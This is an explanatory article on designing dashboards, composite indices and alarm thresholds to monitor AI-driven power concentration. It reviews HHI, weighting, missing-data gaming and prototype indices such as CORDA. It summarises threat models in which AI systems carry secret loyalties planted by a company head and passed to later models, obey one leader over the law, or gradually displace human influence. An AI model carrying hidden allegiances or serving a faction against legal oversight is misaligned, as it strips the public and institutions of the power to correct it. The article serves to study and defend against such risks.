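# Dashboards and action thresholds for monitoring AI power concentration

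## What a monitor of AI power concentration would have to watch

AI power concentration is a process in which artificial intelligence gives one person, company or government, or a small group of them, power that others can no longer effectively contest. So far, rulers have needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and companies have needed staff, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. The worry is that this check may weaken or vanish if AI systems take over the work. A public monitor would gather and publish evidence on whether this is happening, and fix in advance which findings call for action. No government or international body appears to run one. Anyone building one would first have to decide what counts as power and when power counts as concentrated.

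### Power and its concentration

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Power in Dahl's sense is hard to measure because nobody observes what B would have done otherwise. When a company gets the law it wanted, it may have influenced the legislature, or the legislature may have wanted the same law all along. A monitor therefore has to work from what outsiders can observe, which includes who wins open conflicts and who holds the resources that tend to bring power, such as money, computing hardware and troops.

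Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, start from Weber and define the extreme case by three conditions: AI enables a single actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Each part can come about in several ways. An actor may gain power because it alone has the best models or the hardware to run them, or because it gets more out of the same AI than others do, as a government with a large security apparatus might. Disempowerment can mean losing political, economic or military power, or control over information. Entrenchment can follow when a leader no longer needs generals and senior officials, when people can no longer exert pressure by withholding their labour, when a lead in AI makes it easier to extend that lead, or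 when a society cannot function without the AI systems involved.

The definition describes an end state, and a monitor that waited for all three parts would raise the alarm too late for anyone to act. A monitor should therefore watch the process that leads there and raise the alarm when others are losing the means to resist, even if the power has not been used yet.

A large market share, a lead in AI capability, political control and entrenchment can each occur without the others, though public argument often treats them as the same thing. Market share is a fraction of sales. A capability lead is the gap between what one developer's systems can do and what the next best can do. Political control is the ability to direct the state, including its budget, police and army. A position is entrenched when an election, a court, a rival or a strike can no longer take it away. For example, a developer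 that keeps its best system for internal use may have a large capability lead but no sales from that system. A newly elected government with a big majority has political control but may lose it at the next election.

### Three cases, and the routes behind them

By Stead and Hobbs' figures, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A chip maker with such a share in a working democracy has real power over its customers, since it can set prices and decide whose orders to fill first. But voters can still elect a government that taxes it, regulates it or breaks it up. Because the majority keeps its say and the company's position stays open to challenge, the case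 does not meet the definition of AI power concentration. A monitor should still record it, because another actor, such as a government, could take control of a supply bottleneck. The 83% is also a share of sales, which is a poor guide to who runs the chips afterwards.

A head of government who replaces officials with loyal AI systems is a harder case. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes such a scenario. A popular president orders AI systems deployed throughout the executive branch and demands that they put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign and the media protest, but the courts, under pressure, let the plan go ahead.

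Market share hardly matters here, since the president could buy AI from five competing suppliers. AI has already added to the president's power once the last official who might have refused an unlawful order has left. Entrenchment has then begun, because the people who could have blocked or removed a leader are gone, even if the majority can't yet point to anything it has lost and an election is due next year. On a strict reading, the case still falls short of concentration because it involves only one country. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says of power grabs in general that no single institution makes all the important decisions today, so whoever seizes one may still be far from total control. Forethought argues, however, that the leaders of a coup in the country at the frontier of AI could go on to dominate other countries. A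 monitor should count the president's case as concentration under way, whatever happens abroad.

Forethought calls the mechanism in this story singular loyalty, meaning that AI staff obey one person, whereas human staff had to be won over. The report describes two other mechanisms. With secret loyalties, the head of an AI company might have its systems build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which would pass it on in turn until compromised systems reached the army. With exclusive access, a few executives or officials would reserve the strongest systems for themselves and use them for strategy, hacking or weapons design. A coup may need little force, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other units stayed out of it. All three mechanisms assume AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the report appeared, and singular and secret loyalties matter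 only once governments and armies deploy such systems. The report also proposes safeguards, including audits for secret loyalties.

In the third case, nobody is trying to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work, which creates an incentive to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. As AI replaces that work, the incentive weakens. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion in favour of further automation. Firms and ministries that insist on human staff lose ground to competitors that automate.

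Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or even get richer while making a shrinking share of economic decisions, and the usual statistics look excellent throughout. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because competition from AI-driven activity raises the price of land, energy and raw materials.

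This case meets the second and third parts of the definition in substance, but it may lack an actor. Kulveit and colleagues take seriously the possibility that power passes to AI systems rather than to a small group of humans. Strictly, some versions of the slow route are therefore not power concentration. A monitor would still be unwise to leave them out, because a population with no labour to withhold is easier for anyone who wants power to rule. Hadshar, in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, warned that gradual dynamics may be as dangerous as deliberate power grabs.

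An alliance between a government and a leading company concentrates power partly through deliberate action and partly through gradual change. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a fictional firm, Apex AI. In 2029 Apex automates AI research, and the US government, afraid of China, places all American AI development under a secret council on which Apex holds three of nine seats. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president tries to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the computing power behind US AI systems, but fails after the council produces economic models that predict collapse. By 2035 the executives could take over the council outright but see no need to, since their AI systems already draft most proposals and evaluate the options. The story has no single date on which a coup happens. At each step the government gets something it wants and becomes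 more dependent on the company.

### How likely it is, and whether it is new

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post in Forethought's newsletter of November 2026, gives the most specific estimate available, a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The figure assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century, and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would halve the figure, then add whatever risk they see in futures where they don't both hold. The post gives wide ranges, which combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and there is no record of past cases to check them against.

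The 23% estimate deserves little weight as a probability, but its breakdown is more useful. More than half of the risk involves a head of government, and the two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a company's own government can see the threat and has the means to stop it. If this breakdown is even roughly right, a monitor that watched only the AI industry would miss most of the risk.

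A sceptic can accept all the market figures above and still see an ordinary competition problem. Chips and data centres cost a great deal to build, so a few firms dominate, as in other industries with high fixed costs. Competition authorities know how to investigate such firms and block their mergers. Power may also stay spread out without special effort. 80,000 Hours, which regards AI power concentration as among the world's most pressing problems, concedes several reasons why it might. AI may never get very good at skills such as persuasion. Automated research may not speed up further AI progress enough to give anyone a lasting lead. Voters, the media and today's officeholders will fight to keep their power, and would-be usurpers may fear that their AI would turn on them. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a hopeful possibility alongside a dark one, which is that cheap AI could let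 citizens check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' own past statements.

The sceptic has good evidence about the industry today. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another in capability for the last couple of years. She is concerned that a lead of a few months could matter much more later. If AI made research ten times faster, a company three months ahead would hold a lead equal to thirty months of progress at the old pace. The two sides therefore disagree less about today's market than about how fast AI will improve AI, which a monitor could try to measure. Competition law also does little to address the president in Forethought's story, who needs no monopoly. The sceptical view fits the chip maker well but doesn't address the other cases.

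### The parts of a monitor

A flood warning service for a river town has all the parts of a monitoring system, so it can illustrate the terms. The monitor is the whole service, including the people who run it and the rules for what follows a warning.

| Part | Meaning | In the flood service | In a monitor of AI power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A regularly measured quantity or coded judgement that stands in for something not directly observable | Height of the water at the bridge | One company's share of computing capacity, or experts' rating of whether officials can still refuse unlawful orders |
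| Dashboard | Several indicators side by side, not merged into one score | Rainfall, soil moisture and river height on one screen | Market, capability and political indicators on one page |
| Composite index | One score computed from several indicators by a stated rule | A flood risk score from 0 to 100 | A concentration score for a country or company |
| Threshold | A level, rate of change or combination of values, fixed in advance, that calls for attention or action | Four metres at the bridge, or a rise of half a metre in an hour | A set share of government decisions that AI makes without human review |
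| Trigger | A rule that attaches a specified response to the crossing of a threshold | At four metres the town closes the riverside road | Above the set share, the legislature must hold a hearing |
| Host | The institution that collects the data, publishes the findings and answers for them | The river agency | A regulator, an international body or an independent institute |

Unlike a river, companies and governments care whether they are being monitored. 80,000 Hours expects those who seek power to hide what they are doing. Even honest actors struggle to share facts about AI capabilities without leaking sensitive ones.

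Some routes to concentrated power are faster than others. A company whose AI had begun to speed up its own research could pull away from its rivals between two annual reports, so a monitor would want to detect this within days or weeks. A few organisations hold the relevant facts: how much of the research AI already does, how far the best internal system is ahead of anything on sale, who may use that system, and whose orders military systems obey when the orders break the law. Sales figures are of little use here because they don't cover systems that a company keeps to itself.

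On the slow route, changes build up over decades until ordinary events cause serious harm, though no single reading looks alarming. To see the change, a monitor needs the same measurements, made in the same way, over many years, starting before the change does. Kulveit and colleagues, who propose metrics of their own, wrote in January 2025 that labour's share of US GDP had stayed at around 60% for over a century. A long fall in that share would be one sign of lost human influence, and a rising share of government revenue from AI companies would be another. Yearly figures are frequent enough for both. Total output would be a bad choice because in relative disempowerment it keeps rising while people's say over the economy shrinks.

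## Combining indicators: one score or several

A monitor that tracks computing capacity, the state's use of AI and the independence of the courts produces readings in different units. The institution hosting it can publish them side by side as a dashboard or merge them into a composite index. Merging lets a good score on one indicator offset a bad score on another, an effect called compensation. A company with vast computing capacity under strict supervision may then score the same as a company with moderate capacity under moderate supervision, although the two pose different dangers.

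### Building a composite index

The standard guide to combining indicators into one score is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It sets out ten steps.

| Step | What the builder does | In an index of AI power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Defines the concept and its parts | Decides whose power counts, and over whom |
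| 2. Data selection | Picks indicators that fit the definition | Chooses, say, computing capacity and court independence |
| 3. Missing data | Decides what to do about gaps | Sets a rule for companies that refuse to report |
| 4. Multivariate analysis | Checks which indicators move together | Finds that chip purchases and computing capacity overlap |
| 5. Normalisation | Puts all indicators on one scale | Turns shares and expert ratings into scores from 0 to 1 |
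| 6. Weighting and aggregation | Merges the scores by a formula | Settles whether strong courts offset a large share of the chips |
| 7. Uncertainty and sensitivity | Varies the earlier choices to see what changes | Tests whether another formula would put another actor on top |
| 8. Back to the data | Breaks the score down again | Shows which indicator drove a rise |
| 9. Links to other variables | Compares the index with outside measures | Checks it against, say, ratings of democracy |
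| 10. Presentation | Chooses tables and charts | Shows trends and gaps as well as totals |

The OECD warns that indices too often mix inputs with outputs, for example by adding research spending to the number of new products. An index of AI power would do the same if it added the chips a company owns, which are a means to power, to the laws it has got through parliament, which are a result of power. A monitor meant to warn early needs mostly indicators of the means to power, and some of whether anyone can still check those who hold them.

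### Concentration in a single market

Some indicators are summaries themselves. To describe a market with a dozen firms in one number, economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which squares each firm's share and adds up the squares:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ is the first firm's share as a fraction of the market, s₂ the second firm's, and so on. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. A market of three firms with shares of 60%, 20% and 20% has an HHI of 4,400, so it is as concentrated as a market of about 2.3 equal-sized firms.

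Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each layer of the AI supply chain. Use of leading AI models, measured by traffic on one platform that routes requests to many providers, scored about 1,150, equivalent to a market split equally among nearly nine firms. Cloud computing scored 1,410. Both are below the 1,800 threshold above which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside AI chips, scored 4,174. Advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and logic into a working AI chip, scored 8,100, equivalent to little more than one firm.

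The choice of unit can greatly change how concentrated AI development appears. Akimitsu counts the leading models that each developer released and reports an HHI of around 490 for 2025, equivalent to about twenty equal developers. Grouping the same kind of data by country gives 5,539 for the first seven months of 2026, equivalent to fewer than two equal countries. The same list of models would therefore suggest low concentration to a monitor worried about companies and high concentration to one worried about governments.

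Even with the right unit, the HHI covers only direct shares. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni et al., 2026) points out that it leaves out positions in a network and the coalitions that actors can form. Suppose three shareholders own 49%, 49% and 2% of a company that decides by majority vote. The HHI is about 4,800, close to that of two equal owners. But any two of the three can outvote the third, so the owner of 2% has as much voting power as each of the others. The index can also count several firms as rivals when one investor controls them all through a chain of ownership.

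A high HHI can also mean that an efficient firm has won customers fairly. The index doesn't cover courts, armies or AI systems that a developer keeps for itself, so a monitor has to combine it with other kinds of indicators.

### Scales and weights

Percentages, expert ratings and months of lead can't go into one sum until they share a scale. A common method is min-max scaling:

scaled score = (x − min) / (max − min)

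Min-max scaling converts an indicator's lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1. If developers' shares of computing capacity run from 0% to 40%, a developer with 20% scores 0.5. If the leader then grows to 80% and the maximum is updated, the developer with 20% drops to 0.25, although its own share hasn't changed. The leader scores 1 both times, so its score doesn't show this growth. One extremely high value also pushes all the other scores close to 0, where they are hard to tell apart.

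Extreme values don't distort a ranking, but a ranking omits the distances between actors, so the leader comes first whether it holds 30% of capacity or 90%. Standardised scores measure how many standard deviations each actor is from the current average, so if oversight weakened equally in every country, no country's score would change. To detect change, a monitor should therefore use min-max scaling with bounds that stay the same from year to year, such as 0% and 100% for a share.

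The next choice is how much weight to give each indicator. According to the OECD, weights are value judgements whichever method produces them, and so are the equal weights that most indices use. If an index has five market indicators and one on the courts, equal weights give the market five-sixths of the score. An index that includes both chip purchases and computing capacity also gives extra weight to one factor, because the two indicators measure much the same thing.

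Statistical methods can set weights from the correlations in the data, but they tend to give less weight to any indicator that moves independently of the rest. That would be a serious flaw in monitoring AI power concentration, because a sudden weakening of the courts may matter most when no other indicator has moved. Experts can also divide a fixed number of points among the indicators, which works for up to ten or twelve of them. The choice of method affected rankings in the OECD's worked example, a United Nations index of technological achievement, where South Korea came fifth under equal weights and second when experts compared the indicators in pairs.

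### What each formula says about oversight

The last step is to merge the scores. For example, two actors, X and Y, might each have three risk scores between 0 and 1. Compute share measures how much computing capacity the actor controls, and state deployment measures how much the government relies on the actor's AI. Weakness of oversight is 0 when courts, legislators and regulators can reliably stop the actor and 1 when nobody can. X scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, so it has enormous means but is under strong oversight. Y scores 0.6 on all three.

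The two usual formulas are:

arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) / 3

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × x₃)^(1/3)

A worst-indicator rule takes the highest risk score. The reversed geometric mean in the table subtracts each score from 1, takes the geometric mean of the results, and subtracts that mean from 1. The last column shows X after its oversight has collapsed, which brings all three of its scores to 0.9.

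| Rule | X | Y | X after oversight collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Reversed geometric mean | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Worst indicator | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

X ranks slightly higher under the arithmetic mean. With this mean, oversight offsets concentrated resources at a fixed rate, so a 0.1 improvement in oversight cancels a 0.1 rise in compute share, however large that share already is.

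The geometric mean gives Y a much higher risk score than X. It multiplies the indicators, so halving the weakness of oversight cancels a doubling of compute share, and perfect oversight brings the risk to zero whatever else the actor controls. The JRC's *INFORM RISK Methodology* uses the same approach at the top level of INFORM, an index of the risk of humanitarian crises. The index combines exposure to hazards, vulnerability and lack of coping capacity, and the risk is zero if any of them is zero. This makes sense for cyclones, which do no harm to people if they hit uninhabited places. Applying it to AI assumes that oversight which works today will still work once an actor with X's means pushes against it. In Forethought's story of the president who replaces officials with AI, the courts give way under pressure. Oversight and means are not independent, and the geometric mean gives X a lot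 of credit for oversight that X may be able to destroy.

A geometric mean is pulled towards the lowest score it combines. In the OECD's illustration, where high scores are good, a country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 gets 2.14 and a country with four sixes gets 6, so the formula penalises uneven performance. On a risk scale, where low scores are good, the same formula rewards uneven performance, which builders can easily overlook. *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index* (Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, 2024) describes how INFORM's developers avoid this when they merge indicators. They reverse the scores before taking a geometric mean and reverse the result afterwards, so that high risks stand out. This raises X from 0.43 to 0.79.

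The worst-indicator rule allows no compensation. It flags X immediately, which is right if great means are dangerous regardless of the courts. But X's score stays at 0.90 when its oversight collapses, so the rule misses the change a monitor most needs to notice. The geometric mean more than doubles in the same case. A monitor would want to watch X's means now and also raise the alarm if its oversight fails, and none of the four formulas does both well.

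Sensitivity analysis shows how much the ranking depends on such choices. If w is the weight on oversight and the other two indicators share the rest, X's weighted arithmetic mean is 0.9 − 0.8w, while Y's is always 0.6. X leads with equal weights (w = 33%), but Y leads once w exceeds 37.5%. With a weighted geometric mean, Y leads once w exceeds about 18%. Measurement error matters just as much, because if X's weakness of oversight were really 0 rather than 0.1, X and Y would tie on the simple average.

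Some real indices pass such tests. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek found INFORM's scores and risk categories robust to changes in weights, formulas and the treatment of missing data. The Human Development Index, which the United Nations builds from life expectancy, schooling and income, does worse. The working paper *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness* reports that more than two-thirds of countries' improvements on it between 1980 and 2013 were not robust to other weights.

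### When an actor hides a score

All of this assumes that the host has every score. A third actor, Z, has true risk scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, which average 0.53. Z hides the 0.9, so the host has to decide what value to use in its place.

| Treatment of the gap | Z's average | When hiding a score pays |
|---|---|---|
| None needed, Z discloses | 0.53 | – |
| Skip the missing score | 0.35 | When it is above the average of the other two |
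| Impute a typical value, here 0.5 | 0.40 | When it is above 0.5 |
| Penalise by assuming the worst, 1 | 0.57 | Never |

Skipping a missing figure lowers Z's score by a third, though it looks neutral, and would put the score below an alarm level of, say, 0.5. Every actor can also work out from this rule which figure to withhold.

The usual statistical remedy for missing data is imputation, which fills each gap with an estimate. It works when data are missing by chance or for reasons that other variables explain. The OECD distinguishes these cases from data that are missing because of their own value, as when rich households decline to report their income. Most imputation methods assume that this isn't happening, and no statistical test can reveal whether it is. It would happen if a company concealed how far ahead its internal systems are. An estimate for that company would be based on the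 companies that do report, which are those with the least to hide. Multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values, represents the uncertainty better but relies on the same assumption unless the dashboard's builder explicitly models the secrecy.

INFORM sets some missing values to zero, for instance on exposure to Ebola, because countries without the disease have nothing to report. But when data from AI developers or security agencies is missing, the reason is usually unknown, and entering zero would assume the lowest possible risk.

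Penalising missing data removes the reward for secrecy, but it treats a small company without the staff to measure something, or one that secrecy law bars from publishing, like a company with something to conceal. It can also produce false alarms. Z also has little incentive to disclose, since disclosing lowers its score only from 0.57 to 0.53.

The most honest way to report Z's average is as a range, from 0.23 to 0.57, because the third score could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Akimitsu leaves the squared shares of unreported small firms out of the HHI, which makes the result a lower bound. A lower bound suits a study meant to avoid overstating concentration. For an alarm, the upper end matters more, and a host could reasonably use it whenever an actor is able to report but refuses. Akimitsu also labels every figure as measured, derived, modelled or a proxy, and INFORM's developers publish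 a separate data reliability index for each country.

### The argument over a single score

People who favour composite indices say that a single score gets noticed. Journalists can report it, voters can use it to compare countries or years, and politicians can't easily explain away a fall. The World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked countries by how easy it was to run a company, drew thousands of news stories, and its producers argued that one simple ranking created pressure for reform. A formula fixed in advance also stops officials from quoting whichever indicator looks good. Averaging several noisy measurements of the same thing can also reduce the error.

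The best-known critic, Martin Ravallion, then director of the World Bank's research group, contrasts two kinds of composite in *Mashup Indices of Development* (2011). National income adds up goods at their market prices, and economic theory explains when prices make good weights. In what he calls a mashup index, only the available data limit the producer's choice of indicators and weights. In a guest post for Oxfam, *World Bank research director critiques the new UN poverty index*, he compared this to adding apples and oranges without knowing their relative price. An index of AI power concentration would be a mashup in his sense, since there is no theory for weighting data centres against judges.

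In 2010 the Human Development Index switched to a geometric mean, mainly so that a high score on one component would make up less for a low score on another. Ravallion found that this created trade-offs the index's producers hadn't intended. By his calculation, an extra year of life expectancy counted for as much as about 50 cents of income per person in Zimbabwe, but almost $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe's income was so low that its life expectancy would have had to exceed 150 years for the country to reach the next-lowest score. A geometric mean can have a similar effect in an AI index. If X's weakness of oversight is 0.1, a rise in its compute share from 0.9 to a complete monopoly moves the mean only from 0.43 to 0.45.

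Francisco Rodríguez, who defended the index for the United Nations, replied that it was never meant as a full measure of welfare, so it was wrong to read monetary values into it. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that Rodríguez had also criticised the old version for its constant trade-offs, a criticism that makes sense only if trade-offs matter. Ravallion's argument is stronger, because any formula that merges two scores fixes how much of one makes up for how much of the other, whether or not anybody intended it.

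Weights can change decisions even when differently weighted versions of an index correlate at 0.95 or more, as they often do. These high correlations are also used to argue that weights make little difference in practice. Ravallion tested this argument on the World Bank's ratings of government policy, which help decide how much cheap credit poor countries receive. Scores with extra weight on governance correlated at 0.96 with equally weighted ones, but he estimated that the heavier weighting gave 16 of the 77 countries at least 20% more money and 15 at least 20% less. A monitor with triggers would have the same problem, because a small change in a score can decide whether an actor crosses a threshold.

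When indicators are highly correlated, an index is insensitive to its weights, but merging the indicators also adds little information. When they diverge, as they do in the hard cases of AI power concentration, the result depends on the weights. For example, a dominant chip maker in a healthy democracy scores high on market share and low on political control, while a president with loyal AI officials may do the reverse. An average can put both in the middle of the scale, even though they call for different remedies.

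A dashboard still leaves readers to weigh its indicators themselves, and partisans pick the ones they like. It doesn't prevent gaming either. Ravallion recounts how a cabinet minister, under orders to improve his country's place in the Doing Business ranking, changed a few rules and admitted that this would make little difference to the economy. A company could game any published indicator in the same way, whether or not it is combined with others into a single score.

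Ravallion wants to improve composites, not abolish them. He grants that the Human Development Index drew attention to health and schooling, and he would like producers to publish the uncertainty and let users set their own weights online. Adjustable weights work for public debate, but a trigger needs one version that everybody has agreed on beforehand. A monitor could still publish a composite as a headline, with its range and components beside it, but should not use the composite alone to decide when to raise the alarm.

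### A dashboard with a few rules

A middle course is to keep the indicators separate and define in advance a few combinations that call for attention. INFORM contains a modest precedent. Two of its indicators grade the intensity of armed conflict in steps. Averaging these grades makes little statistical sense, so its developers used expert judgement to write rules that assign a score to each combination.

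Two rules would cover much of what is needed for the three risk scores used above. The first would trigger a warning when weakness of oversight and at least one of the other two scores are above 0.5. The second would call for closer watching when compute share and state deployment are both above 0.8, however strong oversight is. Y meets the first rule and X the second, so each appears on the list for a stated reason. A strong court keeps X out of the more serious warning category, but X would still be watched more closely. If X's oversight collapsed, X would meet the first rule too, a change that the worst-indicator rule missed.

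Separate scores also make secrecy easier to see. If Z withholds its score for weakness of oversight, it meets neither rule, because its other two scores are low. But the dashboard still shows the blank, which an average of 0.35 would have hidden. A host could add a rule that counts a withheld score as above the threshold until the actor supplies it.

Rules of this kind also have drawbacks. A threshold of 0.5 flags an actor at 0.51 but not one at 0.49, although no measurement of oversight is that precise. Setting the thresholds takes as much judgement as setting weights. Ten indicators also form 45 pairs and 120 triples, so a host free to choose among them after seeing the data could find a rule to accuse or excuse almost anyone. The rules therefore have to be few, and the host has to publish them before the readings come in.

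## Proposed indices and working prototypes

Researchers have designed several indices and dashboards for AI's effect on power, and a few of these have produced figures. They variously measure the power that groups such as governments and companies have over one another, the vulnerability of countries, the links between firms, or the influence people keep over decisions. None sets a numerical threshold for action.

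### Power between pairs of actors

The AI Power Disparity Index, which a group of academics proposed in 2025, is the most ambitious design, but it has no data yet. It builds on Dahl's idea that power is a relation between two actors. The index would therefore describe a company's power over a government, a university and the public separately, under six headings each, rather than treat the company as having a total amount of power.

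| Entry | Meaning | A company's power over a university |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources that A can draw on | Money, data, computing capacity |
| Means | Ways in which A uses them to influence B | Funding research, hiring away staff |
| Scope | Parts of B's behaviour that A can affect | The choice of research topics |
| Degree | How far A changes the probability that B acts in a certain way | The chance of a given project rises from 20% to 50% |
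| Cost to A | What it costs A to use its influence | The price of the grants |
| Cost to B | What it costs B to comply, or to refuse | Lost independence, or lost funding |

Separating bases from means helps avoid the mixing of inputs and outputs that the OECD warns about. A stock of chips is a base, and it has no effect until its owner threatens to withhold the chips. The last entry is less clear, because the proposal describes it once as what a party would lose by complying and once as what it would lose by refusing. These losses have opposite effects, since a university that would lose half its budget by refusing is in a weak position, while one that would lose its reputation by complying has a reason to resist.

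The designers start with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. These have 12 relationships, since A's power over B differs from B's power over A. Each relationship has six entries, for a total of 72. The designers suggest that the final version could split the technology sector into ten actors, which would make 13 actors, 156 relationships and 936 entries.

Splitting the four groups would be worth the extra work when monitoring AI power concentration. If one AI company bought all its rivals, the technology sector might have the same power over government as before, so an index of four groups would show no change. The index would also miss a president subduing the courts, because both belong to the government group. The designers acknowledge that none of the groups is uniform, but they leave the final list of actors to a panel of experts.

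The panel would also choose the indicators, using a variation of the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. In the first round, the experts would answer an open question about what such an index should capture. In later rounds they would settle the indicators, the data sources and how to handle gaps, stopping once their answers no longer changed. The answers would be anonymous because the panel would include people from technology companies, universities, government and civil society, and those with more standing might otherwise silence the rest. Even anonymously, though, a company's expert could argue in every round against an indicator that would make the company look powerful.

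The designers want to publish results at three levels: a profile of each actor, a set of figures for each relationship, and a written report that explains them. They allow the figures to be added up but warn that the dimensions may not be comparable. They also acknowledge that any such measure simplifies and that its indicators are only approximate. For example, the number of press releases an organisation issues is a poor indicator of how much it influences which topics the media cover.

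So far, only the framework exists, which is the first of the OECD's ten steps. The designers' preliminary view is that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups, based on trends such as growing private investment, but they haven't measured this. They compare the index to the HHI in American competition law, which has a published threshold for highly concentrated markets, but they haven't yet set a threshold of their own. They don't aim for equal power, since a government should have more say over laws than a company has, so they need another standard for when an imbalance is too large.

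### A vulnerability score for countries

CORDA, a pilot index from 2026, scores 27 countries on how vulnerable they are to democratic backsliding that AI makes worse. A high score means low vulnerability. The score is the simple mean of five drivers: economic inequality, the information environment, conflict within the elite, the state's capacity to regulate AI, and polarisation.

Only 29 of the index's 117 indicators concern AI. The other 88 are ordinary indicators of democratic health. The index's designers added these so that an authoritarian state would lose more points than a democracy with the same AI capability. They reasoned that even weak AI is dangerous where power concentrates easily. This is plausible, but it is based on a conversation with a colleague about still-unpublished case studies.

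Denmark came first with 86.2 and China last with 28.6, and the top ten were all liberal democracies. Three-quarters of the index's indicators measure the health of democracy, so it would probably have produced a similar ranking before chatbots became widely known. A monitor could make the same data more informative by showing the AI and democracy indicators side by side. A fall in the AI indicators would then be visible even in a country with strong courts.

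Polarisation was the lowest-scoring of the five drivers in the top two-thirds of countries, and almost never the lowest in the bottom third. But polarisation scores varied much less between countries than the others did, with a range of about 32 points against roughly 60. Strong democracies score far higher than the rest on the other four drivers, so polarisation comes out lowest there even when it is no worse than elsewhere. The pattern therefore does not show that polarisation is a special weakness of democracies.

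The ranking was almost always stable when the designers varied their methods for filling gaps, scaling and weighting, but it changed when they replaced the arithmetic mean with a geometric one. New Zealand, with its relatively weak polarisation score, fell from 10th to 19th. The designers chose the arithmetic mean for its simplicity and say a formula rewarding balanced scores would be just as defensible.

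They also decided not to penalise missing data, so an indicator counts only for countries that have a figure for it. This is understandable with 27 countries and patchy statistics, but it rewards secrecy, just as skipping Z's missing score does.

The larger gap is that the pilot's driver for state capacity leaves out the use of AI inside the executive branch, though it covers the danger that AI outpaces regulators. The president in Forethought's story could replace every official with a loyal AI system, and the score would stay the same until the ordinary democracy indicators began to fall. The designers know of this gap and plan to work on it. They also argue for measuring risk early, while small changes are still reversible, but they don't specify what score, or change in score, should count as a warning.

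### Signs of lost human influence

CORDA is meant to detect political actors who exploit AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for the slow route to power concentration, which nobody has to intend. Their economic metrics include labour's share of income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. On culture, they suggest tracking how much widely consumed content AI produces and how common close relationships between people and AI become. Their political metrics include AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still understand the law.

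Kulveit and colleagues list these for others to develop and give no formula or thresholds. Several would be hard to interpret without a comparison. Tax codes grew long and hard to read without AI, so a rise in legal complexity would count as evidence only if it sped up where legislators began to use AI for drafting.

*Tracking AI Influence*, a web dashboard based on the idea of gradual disempowerment, shows indicators of AI's influence on economic, cultural and social systems alongside recent news. The news helps with events that no regular statistic covers, such as a ministry handing a task to an AI system. It can also mislead, because an increase in stories may only reflect greater interest among journalists. The site's stated purpose is to gather metrics and does not include setting warning levels.

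### Counting ties between firms

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of data. The researchers started with 36 developers of large models and ran automated searches for news, press releases and company blogs for each month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then extracted every relationship described in these documents, such as an investment, a partnership or a supply deal. After filtering, the network contains 4,520 organisations and more than 37,000 ties. When the researchers checked a random sample of 50 relationships by hand, 45 were fully correct, one had the wrong status and four had sources they could not check.

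The researchers also measured concentration among companies. For 740 computing and hardware companies, they report a Gini coefficient of 0.881, which indicates extreme inequality. The coefficient is 0 when every company has the same share and approaches 1 when one company in a large group has everything. However, the HHI for the same companies is only 0.054, or 540 on the 10,000-point scale. This is equivalent to about 18 equal firms and far below the US threshold of 1,800.

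The two results are consistent because the Gini coefficient compares all the companies in the data, so it rises when there are many small ones, while the HHI depends almost entirely on the largest companies. Two hypothetical markets show how much the two measures can differ.

| Market | Gini coefficient | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal firms and nobody else | 0 | 5,000 |
| 100 equal firms with all the ties, 640 firms with almost none | 0.86 | 100 |
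| Computing and hardware, as Cen and colleagues measured it | 0.88 | 540 |

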